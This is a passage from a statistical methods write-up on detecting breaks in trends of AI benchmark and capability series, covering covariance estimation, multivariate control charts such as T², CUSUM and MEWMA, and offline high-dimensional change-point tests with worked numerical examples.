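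Shrinkage makes such errors smaller. The economists Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed mixing the sample covariance matrix S with a simpler target matrix T:

(1 − a)S + aT,

where the data determine the weight a so as to minimise the expected squared error. If T assumes no correlation and a is 0.3, the estimate of 0.95 shrinks to 0.67 and T² falls to 1.5.

A test on the sum of the series depends on the shrinkage target. If ten series have a correlation of 0.8 and the analyst shrinks it to 0.56, the estimated standard deviation of their sum is 7.8 instead of 9.1, which makes a shared movement look more significant than it is. Ledoit and Wolf also proposed a target that gives every pair the average correlation, which avoids most of this bias. With very few dates, an analyst might simply use the average correlation for every pair.

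Tveten and colleagues estimate the covariance between series in a way that limits the influence of a few unusual dates. They measure the spread of each series by its median absolute deviation. For each pair of series, they replace the values with their ranks, convert the ranks to the matching points of a normal distribution and calculate the correlation. They then multiply that correlation by the two spreads to get the covariance. This may work less well when there is a lasting break, which can affect half the record.

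### How a break hides itself

If an analyst estimates Σ from a record that contains a break, the shift adds to the apparent noise. Suppose that a share f of the dates come after the break. The pooled covariance is then approximately

Σ + f(1 − f)δδ′.

Using this matrix reduces a true signal strength of s to an apparent strength of s/(1 + f(1 − f)s). For a break halfway through the record (f = 1/2), the apparent strength can never exceed 4, however large the break. In the four-series example with independent noise, a shift of one standard deviation has a true strength of 4 and an apparent strength of 2. Tripling the shift raises the true strength to 36 but the apparent strength only to 3.6.

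The break also creates correlation between independent series. If two such series have unit noise variance and 20 dates, and both rise by three standard deviations halfway through, the expected sample variance of each is 3.4 and their expected covariance is 2.4. The correlation is therefore about 0.7, which would lead the analyst to dismiss the joint rise as shared noise.

Sullivan and Woodall studied a T² chart that estimates the mean and covariance from the whole record and then checks each date separately. They showed that a larger break can be less likely to set off an alarm on this chart. A large shift puts the dates before and after it on opposite sides of the overall mean and inflates the estimated covariance, so both groups look normal.

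They recommended estimating the covariance from the differences between successive observations:

Σ̂ = [1 / (2(n − 1))] × the sum of (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)′.

The factor of 2 is needed because each difference contains the noise of two dates. A level break affects only one of the n − 1 differences, so in the example with 20 dates, the expected variance falls from 3.4 to 1.24 and the false correlation from about 0.7 to 0.19. A slope break adds a little to every later difference, but much less than it adds to deviations from the overall mean.

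### When residuals depend on earlier residuals

Successive differences estimate the noise variance correctly only if the noise is independent from date to date. Suppose the correlation between residuals is 0.5 for neighbouring dates and halves with each further date apart. Successive differences then give half the true variance of a single residual. The average of many residuals also has three times the variance it would have if they were independent, so twelve dates provide about as much information as four independent ones. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) reports simulations in which a T² chart took longer to detect shifts as the correlation between dates or between series increased.

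For averages over time, the analyst needs the long-run covariance matrix, which adds the covariances between residuals at different dates to the covariance at a single date. The widely used Newey–West method estimates these covariances for dates up to a chosen gap ℓ apart and weights those k dates apart by 1 − k/ℓ. A break also distorts this estimate, because it makes residuals on the same side of it look alike. *Relevant change points in high dimensional time series* (2017) warns that an estimate from the full sample may not converge to the right value when the mean changes, so a longer record may not remove the error.

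Liu, Song and Feng (2026), in *Difference-Based High-Dimensional Long-Run Covariance Matrix Estimation for Mean-shift Time Series*, combine differences with this weighting. In the simplest version, the analyst:

1. Chooses a gap h long enough that residuals h dates apart are almost independent.
2. Calculates (xₜ − xₜ₋ₕ)/√2 for each date. A level break affects only h of these differences.
3. Applies the Newey–West weights to the covariances of the differences.

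In a simulation with four breaks, *Difference-based covariance matrix estimate in time series nonparametric regression* (2023) reports a mean squared error of 276 for a difference-based estimate of long-run variance and 974 for one from ordinary regression residuals. *ℓ² Inference for Change Points in High-Dimensional Time Series* (2022) instead uses a robust estimator that limits the influence of extreme values.

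When there are many series, Liu and colleagues also set small covariances to zero or shrink them towards zero. This assumes most pairs of series are nearly uncorrelated, which is doubtful when the data in every series come from the same AI models.

These methods need long records. Twelve quarterly values give only nine differences across a three-quarter gap, and those differences overlap. An analyst can still use a simple estimate of Σ and repeat the test with several plausible correlations. In the example of ten series, the sum is 1.3 standard deviations above zero at ρ = 0.5 and 1.6 at ρ = 0.3. Even the higher figure is only about half that for independent series.

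## Monitoring a handful of series as new models are released

When a company releases a model, an analyst who follows four series gets up to four new residuals at once. Industrial engineers, who similarly take several measurements of each batch of a product, use multivariate control charts. These charts combine each set of residuals into one number and signal a break when that number passes a limit. Some use only the newest residuals, while others also accumulate evidence from earlier ones. Most are designed to detect a shift in any direction, but an analyst who expects every series to speed up can do better with a chart designed to detect only that.

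In the formulas below, Xₜ is the vector of residuals at release t, in standard units, and Σ is the covariance matrix of their noise. The length of a vector v relative to the noise is √(v′Σ⁻¹v), so the length of a shift is the square root of its signal strength.

### Three charts that look in every direction

Hotelling's T² chart calculates T² = Xₜ′Σ⁻¹Xₜ from the newest residuals alone and signals when T² passes a limit. Because the chart doesn't combine evidence across releases, it misses a moderate shift until one release happens to look extreme.

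The multivariate CUSUM that Crosier proposed in 1988 keeps a running total of the residual vectors. The total S starts at zero, and at each release the analyst:

1. Adds the new residuals to the old total and calculates the length C of the result.
2. Resets the total to zero if C is no greater than an allowance k.
3. Otherwise shortens the total by k, multiplying every entry by 1 − k/C.
4. Signals a break if the length of the shortened total, C − k, passes a limit h.

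*Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) reviews this chart and two alternatives that Pignatiello and Runger published in 1990. The better of the two alternatives adds up all n residual vectors since the last reset, without shortening them, and subtracts kn from the length of their sum. If the result is negative, the chart resets.

The other alternative is an ordinary CUSUM of successive T² values. Crosier tried this and a CUSUM of their square roots, and both were slow to detect shifts because T² discards direction. Residuals of (1, 1) followed by (−1, −1) add as much to either CUSUM as two residuals of (1, 1), although only the repeated (1, 1) suggests a lasting rise.

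The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) discounts old residuals gradually. Lowry, Woodall and colleagues (1992), in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, defined it as

Zₜ = rXₜ + (1 − r)Zₜ₋₁,

starting from Z₀ = 0. With r = 0.1, the newest residuals get a weight of 10%, the previous ones 9%, and so on. After many releases the covariance matrix of Z settles at r/(2 − r) times Σ, so the chart signals when

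((2 − r)/r) × Zₜ′Σ⁻¹Zₜ

passes its limit. Setting r = 1 removes the memory and gives Hotelling's chart.

The table applies the three charts to invented residuals from two series whose noise has unit variance and a correlation of 0.5. Both series rise by 1.5 standard deviations after release 2. For a vector (a, b), the squared length is 4/3 × (a² − ab + b²). Each limit gives an average run length of about 200 releases.

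| Release | Series A | Series B | T² | Crosier's CUSUM (k = 0.5) | MEWMA (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Limit | | | 10.6 | 5.49 | 8.64 |

At release 4, adding the new residuals changes Crosier's total from (1.07, 0.83) to (2.17, 2.83), which has length 2.96. Multiplying by 1 − 0.5/2.96 shortens it to (1.80, 2.35), which has length 2.46. The MEWMA vector moves from (0.138, 0.105) to (0.235, 0.294) at the same release, and its statistic is 19 × 4/3 × 0.0726 = 1.84.

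Crosier's chart signals at release 6, four releases after the break. T² stays below half its limit throughout. The MEWMA falls just short of its limit, partly because the formula uses the long-run variance of Z, which is too large for a chart that has just started. The exact variance after t releases is the long-run variance multiplied by 1 − (1 − r)²ᵗ. With that correction, the limit rises slightly to 8.79, but the statistic at release 6 is 11.1, so the MEWMA signals too.

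### Setting the limits

When the baseline is known, the limit for T² comes from the chi-squared distribution. An average run length of 200 requires a false-alarm probability of 0.5% at each release, which gives a limit of 10.6 for two series and 14.9 for four.

Setting the limit for a chart with memory usually requires simulation. Fricker (2007) describes the procedure in *Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance*. The analyst picks a trial limit, simulates data with no break until the chart signals, repeats this many times and averages the run lengths. If the average is too short, the analyst raises the limit and tries again. This also works when residuals depend on earlier ones, provided that the simulated data include that dependence.

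Knoth (2018) calculates run lengths for the MEWMA numerically in *The Steady-State Behavior of Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. With r = 0.1 and an average run length of 200, the limit is 8.64 for two series, 10.78 for three, 12.73 for four and 22.67 for ten.

These limits treat the baseline and Σ as known. When an analyst estimates both from m baseline readings, *Multivariate Control Charts* gives the T² limit for p series as

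p(m + 1)(m − 1)/(m(m − p)) × F,

where F is the matching point of an F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom. With eight baseline readings, the 0.5% limit rises from 10.6 to 38 for two series and from 14.9 to 182 for four. The formula assumes a flat baseline, and fitting a slope would push the limits higher still. With so little data, a T² chart on four series could detect only an enormous break.

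Dependence between successive residuals has the opposite effect and causes too many alarms. Wu (2006), in *The Performance of Multivariate Quality-Control Charts for Autocorrelated Bivariate Data*, simulated two series with limits meant to give an average run length of 200. When each residual had a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the average run length was only 26 for the MEWMA and 22 for Crosier's chart.

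### How quickly the charts respond

The table gives the average number of readings each chart needs to detect a lasting shift in four series. The MEWMA figures are Knoth's, and the T² figures follow from the chi-squared distribution. When nothing changes, both charts average 200 readings before a false alarm.

| Length of shift | T² | MEWMA (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 138 | 35 |
| 1 | 61 | 12 |
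| 2 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Using past readings matters a great deal for detecting small shifts, and even more as series are added. For a shift of length 1, going from two series to ten lengthens the detection delay from 42 readings to 93 for T², but only from 10 to 16 for the MEWMA.

T² is faster only for very large shifts. If four series have a noise correlation of 0.8, a shift of length 3 is a rise of 2.8 standard deviations in each. On the ECI, where records scatter by about 1.2 points around the trend, that is a jump of 3.3 points. The jump in September 2024 was larger, at nearly five points, so a T² chart with a well-estimated baseline would probably have detected a similar jump in all four series at the first release.

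The choice between Crosier's chart and the MEWMA matters less. Lowry and colleagues found that the two charts have similar run lengths. In Wu's simulations with independent readings, Crosier's chart was somewhat slower. It needed 33.5 readings to detect a small shift, compared with 28.7 for the MEWMA, and 6.4 to detect a larger one, compared with 4.6.

All these comparisons depend on a chart's state when the break occurs. The table assumes that monitoring starts at the break, with Z at zero. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) argues that such comparisons can mislead and that it is better to measure delays after a chart has been running for some time. For the MEWMA on four series, the difference is small. Knoth puts the delay for a shift of length 1 at 11.4 readings on a long-running chart and 12.2 on a new one.

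### Watching in one direction

An analyst who suspects a general acceleration has a more specific question than whether anything changed. Healy showed in 1987 that if the direction of the shift δ is known, the best CUSUM for several series is an ordinary CUSUM of one weighted sum. At each release the analyst calculates

zₜ = δ′Σ⁻¹Xₜ / √(δ′Σ⁻¹δ),

which has unit variance, and enters it in Page's CUSUM, with k set to half the length of the shift worth detecting.

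Wessman shows that, for a shift between two fully specified states, several series can be reduced to a single likelihood-ratio statistic without losing any relevant information. Charts that don't use this statistic can be less efficient.

Healy's weights are equal if every pair of series has the same correlation and all the series are expected to rise equally in standard units. The weighted sum is then a rescaled average. In the two-series example, z = (a + b)/√3. With k = 0.5, the running total is 0, 0, 1.1, 2.4 and 4.0 over the first five releases. A limit of 3.5 gives an average run length of about 200. The total passes that limit at release 5, so this chart signals one release before Crosier's.

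The average is also much easier to calibrate because it has only one variance to estimate, rather than the ten separate entries in the covariance matrix of four series. Estimating a flat baseline and the variance from eight readings raises the one-sided 0.5% limit for a new average from 2.6 standard deviations to 3.7, a modest increase compared with the one for T².

The obvious danger is choosing the wrong direction. Fricker reports that Healy's chart is faster than Crosier's when the shift is exactly as predicted, but slower when the shift is merely close to the prediction. How close the shift must be for Healy's chart to be faster depends on the correlation. The table compares a CUSUM of the average with the MEWMA for four series, when some or all of them rise by one standard deviation. The delays for the average come from a standard approximation, and the MEWMA delays are interpolated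 from Knoth's results.

| Series that shifted | Noise correlation | CUSUM of the average | MEWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Three | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| One | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| All four | 0.8 | 7 | 11 |
| Three | 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| One | 0.8 | 51 | 5 |

If the noise is independent, averaging the series still works when one of them fails to move. It doesn't when the noise has a correlation of 0.8, because averaging discards the differences between series that the MEWMA uses. But an analyst who only wants to detect a general acceleration may not mind being slow to notice other changes.

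Unequal weights need more care. Suppose the noise in two series has a correlation of 0.8, and the analyst expects a break to raise one series by a full standard deviation and the other by half of one. Healy's weights are then in the ratio 2 to −1, so a rise in the second series counts against a break. These weights are optimal if the forecast is right, but a small error in the expected shifts or the correlation could change the sign of the second weight. Equal weights are safer unless there is good evidence for others.

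Some charts assume the sign of a shift but not its exact proportions across the series. A chart that detects shifts in any direction also signals when progress slows, and Fassò points out that these signals are false alarms for someone interested only in increases. To avoid them, Fricker runs Crosier's chart but resets any negative entry in the running total to zero. In simulations with six series, this usually detected increases sooner than the original chart, except for small shifts in highly correlated series.

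Fricker also tried the one-sided chart on daily counts of respiratory complaints at five hospitals, alongside a separate CUSUM for each hospital. Both approaches detected most of the same flu outbreaks, within about a day of each other. An advantage in simulations may therefore be hard to see in real data, where outbreaks rarely begin as sudden jumps.

### Finding the series that moved

An alarm from a multivariate chart does not show which series caused it. Mason, Young and Tracy split T² into parts that belong to individual series. The first part is the squared residual of one series alone. The second takes the residual of another series, subtracts the part predicted from the first series, squares the result, and divides it by the remaining variance. Continuing this way through the other series gives parts that add up to T².

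Suppose two series have a noise correlation of 0.8 and residuals of 2.4 and 0.2 at the latest release. T² is 14.0, above the limit of 10.6. The two possible orders split it differently:

| Order | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B given A | 5.8 | 8.2 | 14.0 |
| B, then A given B | 0.04 | 13.9 | 14.0 |

When nothing has changed, each part exceeds 3.8 only 5% of the time. B looks normal alone, but A is unusually high both alone and given B. The most likely explanation is that A rose and B did not. The large figure for B given A means only that B did not rise with A.

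The number of possible orders grows from 24 for four series to more than 3.6 million for ten. A common shortcut is to leave out each series in turn and calculate how much T² falls. The fall equals that series' part of the decomposition when it comes last in the order, here 13.9 for A and 8.2 for B.

Hawkins's regression-adjusted variables contain the same information but keep the sign. For each series, the analyst predicts its residual from the residuals of all the other series, subtracts the prediction and divides by the standard deviation of what is left. In the example, the adjusted values are 3.7 for A and −2.9 for B. Hawkins proposed running a separate CUSUM on each adjusted variable, assuming that usually only one series shifts.

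That assumption makes the method poor at detecting general acceleration. With four series and a noise correlation of 0.8, a rise of one standard deviation in a single series moves its adjusted value by 1.95. If all four rise by that amount, each adjusted value moves by only 0.15, because the other three series predict most of the rise. So an alarm on the average suggests that the series moved together if the adjusted values are unremarkable.

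For a chart with memory, the analyst should diagnose the accumulated vector instead of the latest residuals. At release 6 in the earlier example, Crosier's total is (4.8, 4.9), so both series contributed about equally. Bersimis and colleagues consider the decomposition the most promising method of diagnosis but describe the problem as open. With a dozen noisy readings, an analyst may be able to tell that something changed but not what changed.

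### When residuals drift

The published run lengths assume a level break. After a slope break, the residuals start small and keep growing, so T² detects almost nothing at first. Charts with memory do better, but they give early residuals too much weight compared with later ones, which contain more of the signal.

If the expected direction is known, the analyst can match the weights to the drift. For a slope break just before the last n readings, the best statistic is

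(1z₁ + 2z₂ + … + nzₙ) / √(1² + 2² + … + n²),

where z₁ to zₙ are the values of the weighted sum at those readings. The start date is unknown, so the analyst tries every recent one and compares the largest result with a limit found by simulation. If readings are unevenly spaced, the time since the supposed break replaces the weights 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The matched statistic is only slightly better than an equally weighted sum. With a drift of half a standard deviation per reading, its expected value after five readings is 3.7, compared with 3.4 for the equally weighted sum on the same scale. The advantage never exceeds about 15%, however long the drift lasts, so an ordinary CUSUM of the average is a reasonable tool for slope breaks too.

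Errors in the baseline slope are a bigger obstacle, because they also make the residuals drift. One remedy is to refit the line to all the earlier data before each new reading, then chart the error in predicting that reading, divided by the error's standard deviation. These prediction errors don't drift when nothing has changed. But after a break, the refitted line soon starts to follow the new trend. With eight quarterly baseline values and a slope break of half a standard deviation per quarter, the expected values on the chart over the next year are 0.39, 0.63, 0.77 and 0.86. They would be 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 if the analyst knew the true baseline.

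### Choosing the settings

A small r or k gives a chart a longer memory, which helps it detect small shifts but slows its response to large ones. For a shift of length 1, Knoth recommends an r between 0.1 and 0.2, with higher values for larger shifts. The best r falls slightly as the number of series grows.

Long memory has another drawback, which engineers call inertia. If several disappointing releases have pulled Z below zero, an acceleration must cancel them out before the chart can move towards an alarm. Lowry and colleagues therefore recommend running a T² chart alongside any multivariate CUSUM or MEWMA, so that a very large jump can trigger an alarm immediately. Because false alarms from both charts count towards the same total, setting each to an average run length of 400 keeps the combined figure at about 200 or more.

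At three frontier releases a quarter, an average run length of 200 readings is almost 17 years. Even so, a T² chart with this setting has a 26% chance of giving at least one false alarm in the first five years. If successive residuals have a correlation of 0.5 and the analyst ignores it, the MEWMA's average run length is only 26 readings, or about two years.

Delays convert from releases to months in the same way. For a shift of length 1 in four series, the MEWMA takes about a year to signal, and a CUSUM designed for the direction of the shift takes about seven months. An analyst who can accept a false alarm every five years on average could lower the CUSUM's limit from 3.5 to about 2.4, which would shorten its delay from 7.4 releases to about 5, or about five months.

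These times assume that every release adds a value to every series. If a score is missing, the analyst can calculate T² from the remaining series, using their rows and columns of Σ and the chi-squared limit for that number of series. For the CUSUM of the average, the analyst averages the available residuals and divides by the standard deviation of that average. If one evaluator publishes months after a release, the analyst must wait for its scores or decide without them.

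## Testing a past record of many series for a break in a few or in most

Control charts suit someone who checks each new release as it arrives. An analyst who wants to know whether AI progress changed pace in 2024 can instead run an offline test, which searches a finished record and uses the data on both sides of every candidate date. Offline tests can also handle many more series, such as Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks, which are far too many for T².

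The record consists of p series of residuals in standard units, observed on n dates. If there was a break, it affected s of the series, but the analyst doesn't know which ones or on what date. The tests below look for a level break. Taking the change from each date to the next turns a slope break into a level break, but it doubles the noise variance and makes neighbouring values negatively correlated.

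### The CUSUM of a whole panel

Most offline tests begin with the missing-data CUSUM, calculated for every series and every candidate date t. When there are no gaps, it simplifies to

C(t) = √(t(n − t)/n) × (average after t − average up to t).

The results form a table with p rows and n − 1 columns, called the panel CUSUM.

If a series shifts by θ after date z, its expected CUSUM at that date is θ√(z(n − z)/n). The fraction z(n − z)/n acts as an effective sample size. In a record of 50 dates, it is 12.5 for a break in the middle and 4.5 for a break five dates before the end. A shift of one standard deviation therefore produces an expected CUSUM of 3.5 in the middle but 2.1 near the end, so recent breaks are harder to find.

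The total squared signal is the sum of θ² across the series, multiplied by the effective sample size. The tests differ in how they combine the columns of the panel CUSUM, and the best choice depends on how many series contribute to that signal.

### Squares, maxima and signed sums

At each date, an analyst can sum the squared CUSUMs, take the largest absolute CUSUM, or sum the CUSUMs with their signs. The table compares these choices for 38 series with independent noise and a total squared signal of 20. It assumes that the analyst knows the break is in the middle of a 50-date record and that each test has a 5% false alarm rate.

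| Series that rose | Rise in each (standard deviations) | Power of sum of squares | Power of largest value | Power of signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 62% | 90% | 18% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 62% | 54% | 42% |
| 8 | 0.45 | 62% | 37% | 66% |
| 38 | 0.21 | 62% | 22% | Over 99% |

The sum of squares has the same power in every row because it depends only on the total. Statisticians usually recommend it for dense breaks because they allow for the possibility that some series rise while others fall. If every series is expected to rise, the signed sum is far better.

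### Scanning over subsets

In *High-dimensional change-point detection with sparse alternatives*, Enikeeva and Harchaoui (2013) combine two tests so that the analyst doesn't have to guess s, the number of series that break. The first, which they call the linear statistic, is the sum of squares minus p, the total number of series, divided by √(2p). The second is a scan statistic, which is based on the subset of series with the strongest evidence of a break.

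The scan can find the best subset of any size m by sorting the benchmarks by squared CUSUM and taking the m largest. This avoids trying every subset, and there are about 49 million ways to choose eight benchmarks from 38. The limit for each m has to be high enough to allow for the number of subsets of that size.

Suppose six series have CUSUMs of 3.1, 2.6, 0.9, −0.7, 0.4 and −0.2 at a date chosen in advance. The scan's limits below come from chi-squared distributions and keep its overall false-alarm rate to at most 5%. The last column shows the double CUSUM, a related statistic.

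| Subset size m | Sum of the m largest squares | Scan limit | Double CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 3.40 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 19.8 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 2.58 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 2.28 |

The scan signals a break because the two largest squares together exceed their limit, although the largest alone does not. The sum of all six squares also exceeds its limit. Searching every date in the record would require higher limits.

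In Enikeeva and Harchaoui's simulations with 100 series and 100 dates, the scan was more powerful when three series shifted, and the linear statistic was more powerful when 50 did. They were about equally powerful when the number of shifted series was close to 10, the square root of the total. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed noise with a known variance, and a very large number of series. A constant of about 6.6 in their theoretical limits worked badly, and replacing it with 2 gave much better results. With only 38 benchmarks, it is safer to find the limits by simulation.

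### Testing every series against one limit

Jirak (2015), in *Uniform change point tests in high dimension*, multiplies each series' CUSUM at date t of n by √(t(n − t))/n, then takes the largest value across all series and dates. This weight is 0.5 in the middle of the record and 0.3 when a tenth of the dates remain. The weighting makes false alarms near the ends less likely but reduces power against a recent break.

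With many series, the maximum approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, which gives a 5% limit of 1.98 for 38 series. Calculating the limit directly for 38 independent series with long records gives 1.91, so the Gumbel approximation is slightly too strict. Jirak also found that limits from simulated normal noise often worked much better than the formula. A single benchmark would have to shift by about 1.1 standard deviations in the middle of a 50-date record for the expected value of its test statistic to reach 1.91.

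This test's main advantage is that it identifies which series changed. Because the limit allows for all 38 comparisons, the analyst can list every series that exceeds it. Each series can also have its own break date. But the test may miss a slight acceleration across every benchmark, because all of them could stay below the limit.

### Discarding the small values

*Multiple-change-point detection for high dimensional time series via sparsified binary segmentation* (Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2016) sets every CUSUM below a threshold to zero and adds up the absolute values of the rest. In the six-series example, a threshold of 2 gives a sum of 3.1 + 2.6 = 5.7, while a threshold of 3 gives 3.1.

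The method signals a break if any CUSUM exceeds its threshold, so the threshold must be high enough that noise almost never crosses it. Detection therefore depends only on the largest CUSUM. Adding up the CUSUMs above the threshold helps to locate a break, but can't reveal one too weak to push any single series over the threshold.

Cho (2016), in *Change-point detection in panel data via double CUSUM statistic*, points out that series with more serial dependence need higher thresholds, so the analyst may end up choosing one for each series. The double CUSUM avoids this. At each date, it sorts the absolute CUSUMs and compares the average of the m largest with the rest. One version is

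√(m(2p − m)/(2p)) × (average of the m largest − sum of the rest/(2p − m)).

The analyst calculates this for every m and keeps the largest result, which is 3.40 at m = 2 in the example. The formula in effect adds p series with CUSUMs of zero, so that it doesn't penalise a break that affects most of the real ones. The chosen m isn't a reliable count of the affected series, because some may have shifted too little to contribute.

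### Estimating the weights

In *High-dimensional changepoint estimation via sparse projection*, Wang and Samworth (2017) estimate how much weight each series should get. Their method, inspect, uses a time profile that the series share, as MissInspect does, but it is designed for records without gaps. When the record has a single level break, the expected panel CUSUM is a column of the shifts in each series multiplied by a row that describes the profile. The column gives the best weights when the noise is independent.

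The analyst:

1. Calculates the panel CUSUM.
2. Moves every entry towards zero by λ, setting to zero any entry smaller than λ. Wang and Samworth recommend λ = √(½ log(p log n)), which is 1.58 for 38 series and 50 dates.
3. Finds the column that, multiplied by a row, best reproduces the resulting table. This column is the table's leading left singular vector, and its entries are the weights.
4. Adds up the original series using those weights and runs an ordinary CUSUM on the sum. The estimated break is where that CUSUM is furthest from zero.

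In the six-series example with 50 dates, λ is 1.26. Step 2 reduces the two large CUSUMs to 1.84 and 1.34 and removes the other four. If nearby dates show the same pattern, the weights are about 0.81 and 0.59, and the combined CUSUM is 4.0. An analyst can't compare this value with the usual normal limits, because the weights were chosen to make it large. For their proofs, Wang and Samworth estimate the weights from the odd-numbered dates and the break from the even-numbered ones, but they recommend using every date for both in practice.

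Wang and Samworth compared six methods on simulated records with one break 40% of the way through. The test assumed that a break existed and measured how accurately each method dated it. The table gives the typical error in dates (the root mean squared error) for 500 series. The total shift is the same in every row.

| Dates | Series that shifted | inspect | Scan | Sum of squares | Largest value | Sparsified segmentation | Double CUSUM |
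|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 116 | 22 | 73 | 22 |
| 500 | 500 | 49 | 120 | 115 | 151 | 130 | 148 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 23 | 16 | 160 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 24 | 36 | 25 | 72 | 86 | 73 |

The inspect method did well even when every series shifted. But the shifts were unequal, and ten of the 500 series accounted for 43% of the squared signal. That favours methods like inspect that estimate weights. An equal rise in every series would favour the signed sum, which the comparison did not include.

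### The smallest break that any test can find

Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019), in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, worked out how large the total squared signal must be for any test to detect a break reliably, whatever its date and whichever series it affects. Apart from constant factors, the requirement is

- √(p log log(8n)) if s is at least √(p log log(8n));
- the larger of s log(ep log log(8n)/s²) and log log(8n) if s is smaller than that.

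The logarithms are natural, and e is about 2.718.

The √p comes from the sum of squares, whose noise has a standard deviation of √(2p). When few series shift, a test can avoid most of that noise, but it has to search for the subset that shifted, which adds the logarithm multiplied by s. Not knowing the date of the break adds the double logarithm, which grows only from 1.79 for 50 dates to 2.36 for 5,000.

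For 38 benchmarks and 50 dates, the boundary between sparse and dense breaks is √(38 × 1.79) ≈ 8.2 benchmarks, so a break is sparse if it affects eight or fewer and dense if it affects nine or more. The last column below converts the requirement into a shift in each affected benchmark, assuming that they all shift equally and that the break is in the middle of the record.

| Affected benchmarks | Required squared signal | Shift in each (standard deviations) |
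|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 9.8 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 0.29 |
| 38 | 8.2 | 0.13 |

These figures show only orders of magnitude, so the small fall from 9.8 to 8.2 has no practical meaning. Liu, Gao and Samworth also found the constants for very long records. The dense requirement is exactly twice √(p log log n), and the sparse one is between one and two times s log(p log log n/s²). If similar constants applied to 50 dates, the shifts in the table would need to be up to about 40% larger.

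The test reaches these limits without trying every date. It compares the first t dates with the last t and ignores those in between, for t = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in a 50-date record. To detect a break in only a few series, it discards small differences before adding up the squares. The analyst repeats the test for several values of s and reports a break if any version finds one.

These limits apply to an analyst who knows nothing about the direction of the break. If every benchmark is expected to rise by the same amount, the analyst can average them and test the average as one series. The requirement is then only log log(8n), or 1.8, and the necessary shift in each benchmark falls from 0.13 to 0.06 standard deviations.

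### How dependence changes the limits

That advantage depends heavily on independent noise. When s equals p, Liu, Gao and Samworth replace the dense requirement with the larger of ‖Σ‖F √(log log(8n)) and ‖Σ‖op log log(8n). Here ‖Σ‖F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the noise covariance matrix Σ, and ‖Σ‖op is the largest noise variance of any weighted sum of the series whose squared weights add up to one.

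If every pair of the 38 benchmarks has a noise correlation of 0.5, the required squared signal rises from 8.2 to 35. Knowing that all the benchmarks rise equally no longer reduces it, because the requirement for their average is also 35. Each benchmark must now shift by 0.27 standard deviations.

Correlation between series makes sparse breaks easier to find. If every pair of series has the same correlation γ, the squared signal needed to detect a sparse break is multiplied by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.5, a break in one benchmark needs a squared signal of 2.6 instead of 5.2. The test subtracts the median CUSUM across all series, which removes most of the shared noise. Liu, Gao and Samworth proved that this works when the number of affected series, s, is at most (p log log(8n))^(1/5), which allows only two affected benchmarks in this example. Subtracting the median would also remove a general acceleration,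 so the test is unsuitable for detecting one.

Serial dependence can do even more damage. In the earlier example, where the correlation is 0.5 for neighbouring dates and halves with each further date, the correlations between one date and all the others add up to at most B = 2. For a dense break, the requirement becomes approximately

Bp + (1 + B)√(p log log(8n)),

or about 101 for 38 benchmarks, twelve times the independent figure. Most of the increase comes from Bp, which arises because the analyst doesn't know how large the sum of squares should be when nothing has changed. A good estimate of the serial dependence could remove much of that term, but short records rarely provide one.

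Wang and Samworth describe inspect as robust to dependence between series and over time, but their simulations don't fully support this for AI data. In the simulation where every pair of series was correlated, the correlations were below 0.01, far smaller than those between AI benchmarks. When values at neighbouring dates had a correlation of about 0.55, the typical error in the estimated break date was 30 dates, compared with about 3 for independent noise. Letting each series break up to ten dates before or after the common date raised the error to only about 6.

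### Setting thresholds by resampling

Theoretical limits depend on assumptions about the noise, so analysts often estimate the limits from the record itself. The simplest way is to shuffle the dates many times and recompute the statistic each time, as Liu and Chen do. A 5% test signals a break if the original statistic exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. Moving all the values for a date together preserves the correlation between series, whatever its form.

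But shuffling destroys serial dependence. In the example where B = 2, a nominal 5% test would give false alarms about 26% of the time, even with one series and a date chosen in advance.

A block bootstrap keeps neighbouring dates together, but a break in the record still inflates the apparent noise. Jirak warns that a naive block bootstrap "can go severely wrong" and proposes these steps:

1. Estimate a break date for each series.
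2. Subtract the average before that date from the earlier values and the average after it from the later ones. Set any block that contains the date to zero.
3. Divide the record into blocks of consecutive dates. Multiply each block by a random number from a standard normal distribution, using the same number for every series.
4. Recalculate the largest CUSUM, repeat many times with new random numbers, and use the 95th percentile as the limit.

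Using the same number for every series preserves the correlation between them. This matters for the maximum test because the Gumbel distribution applies only if correlations fade as series get further apart in some ordering. AI benchmarks have no such ordering and may all be correlated. Jirak proved that a limit based on the Gumbel formula still controls false alarms in that case, though that limit may be too strict. A bootstrap limit can recover some of the lost power.

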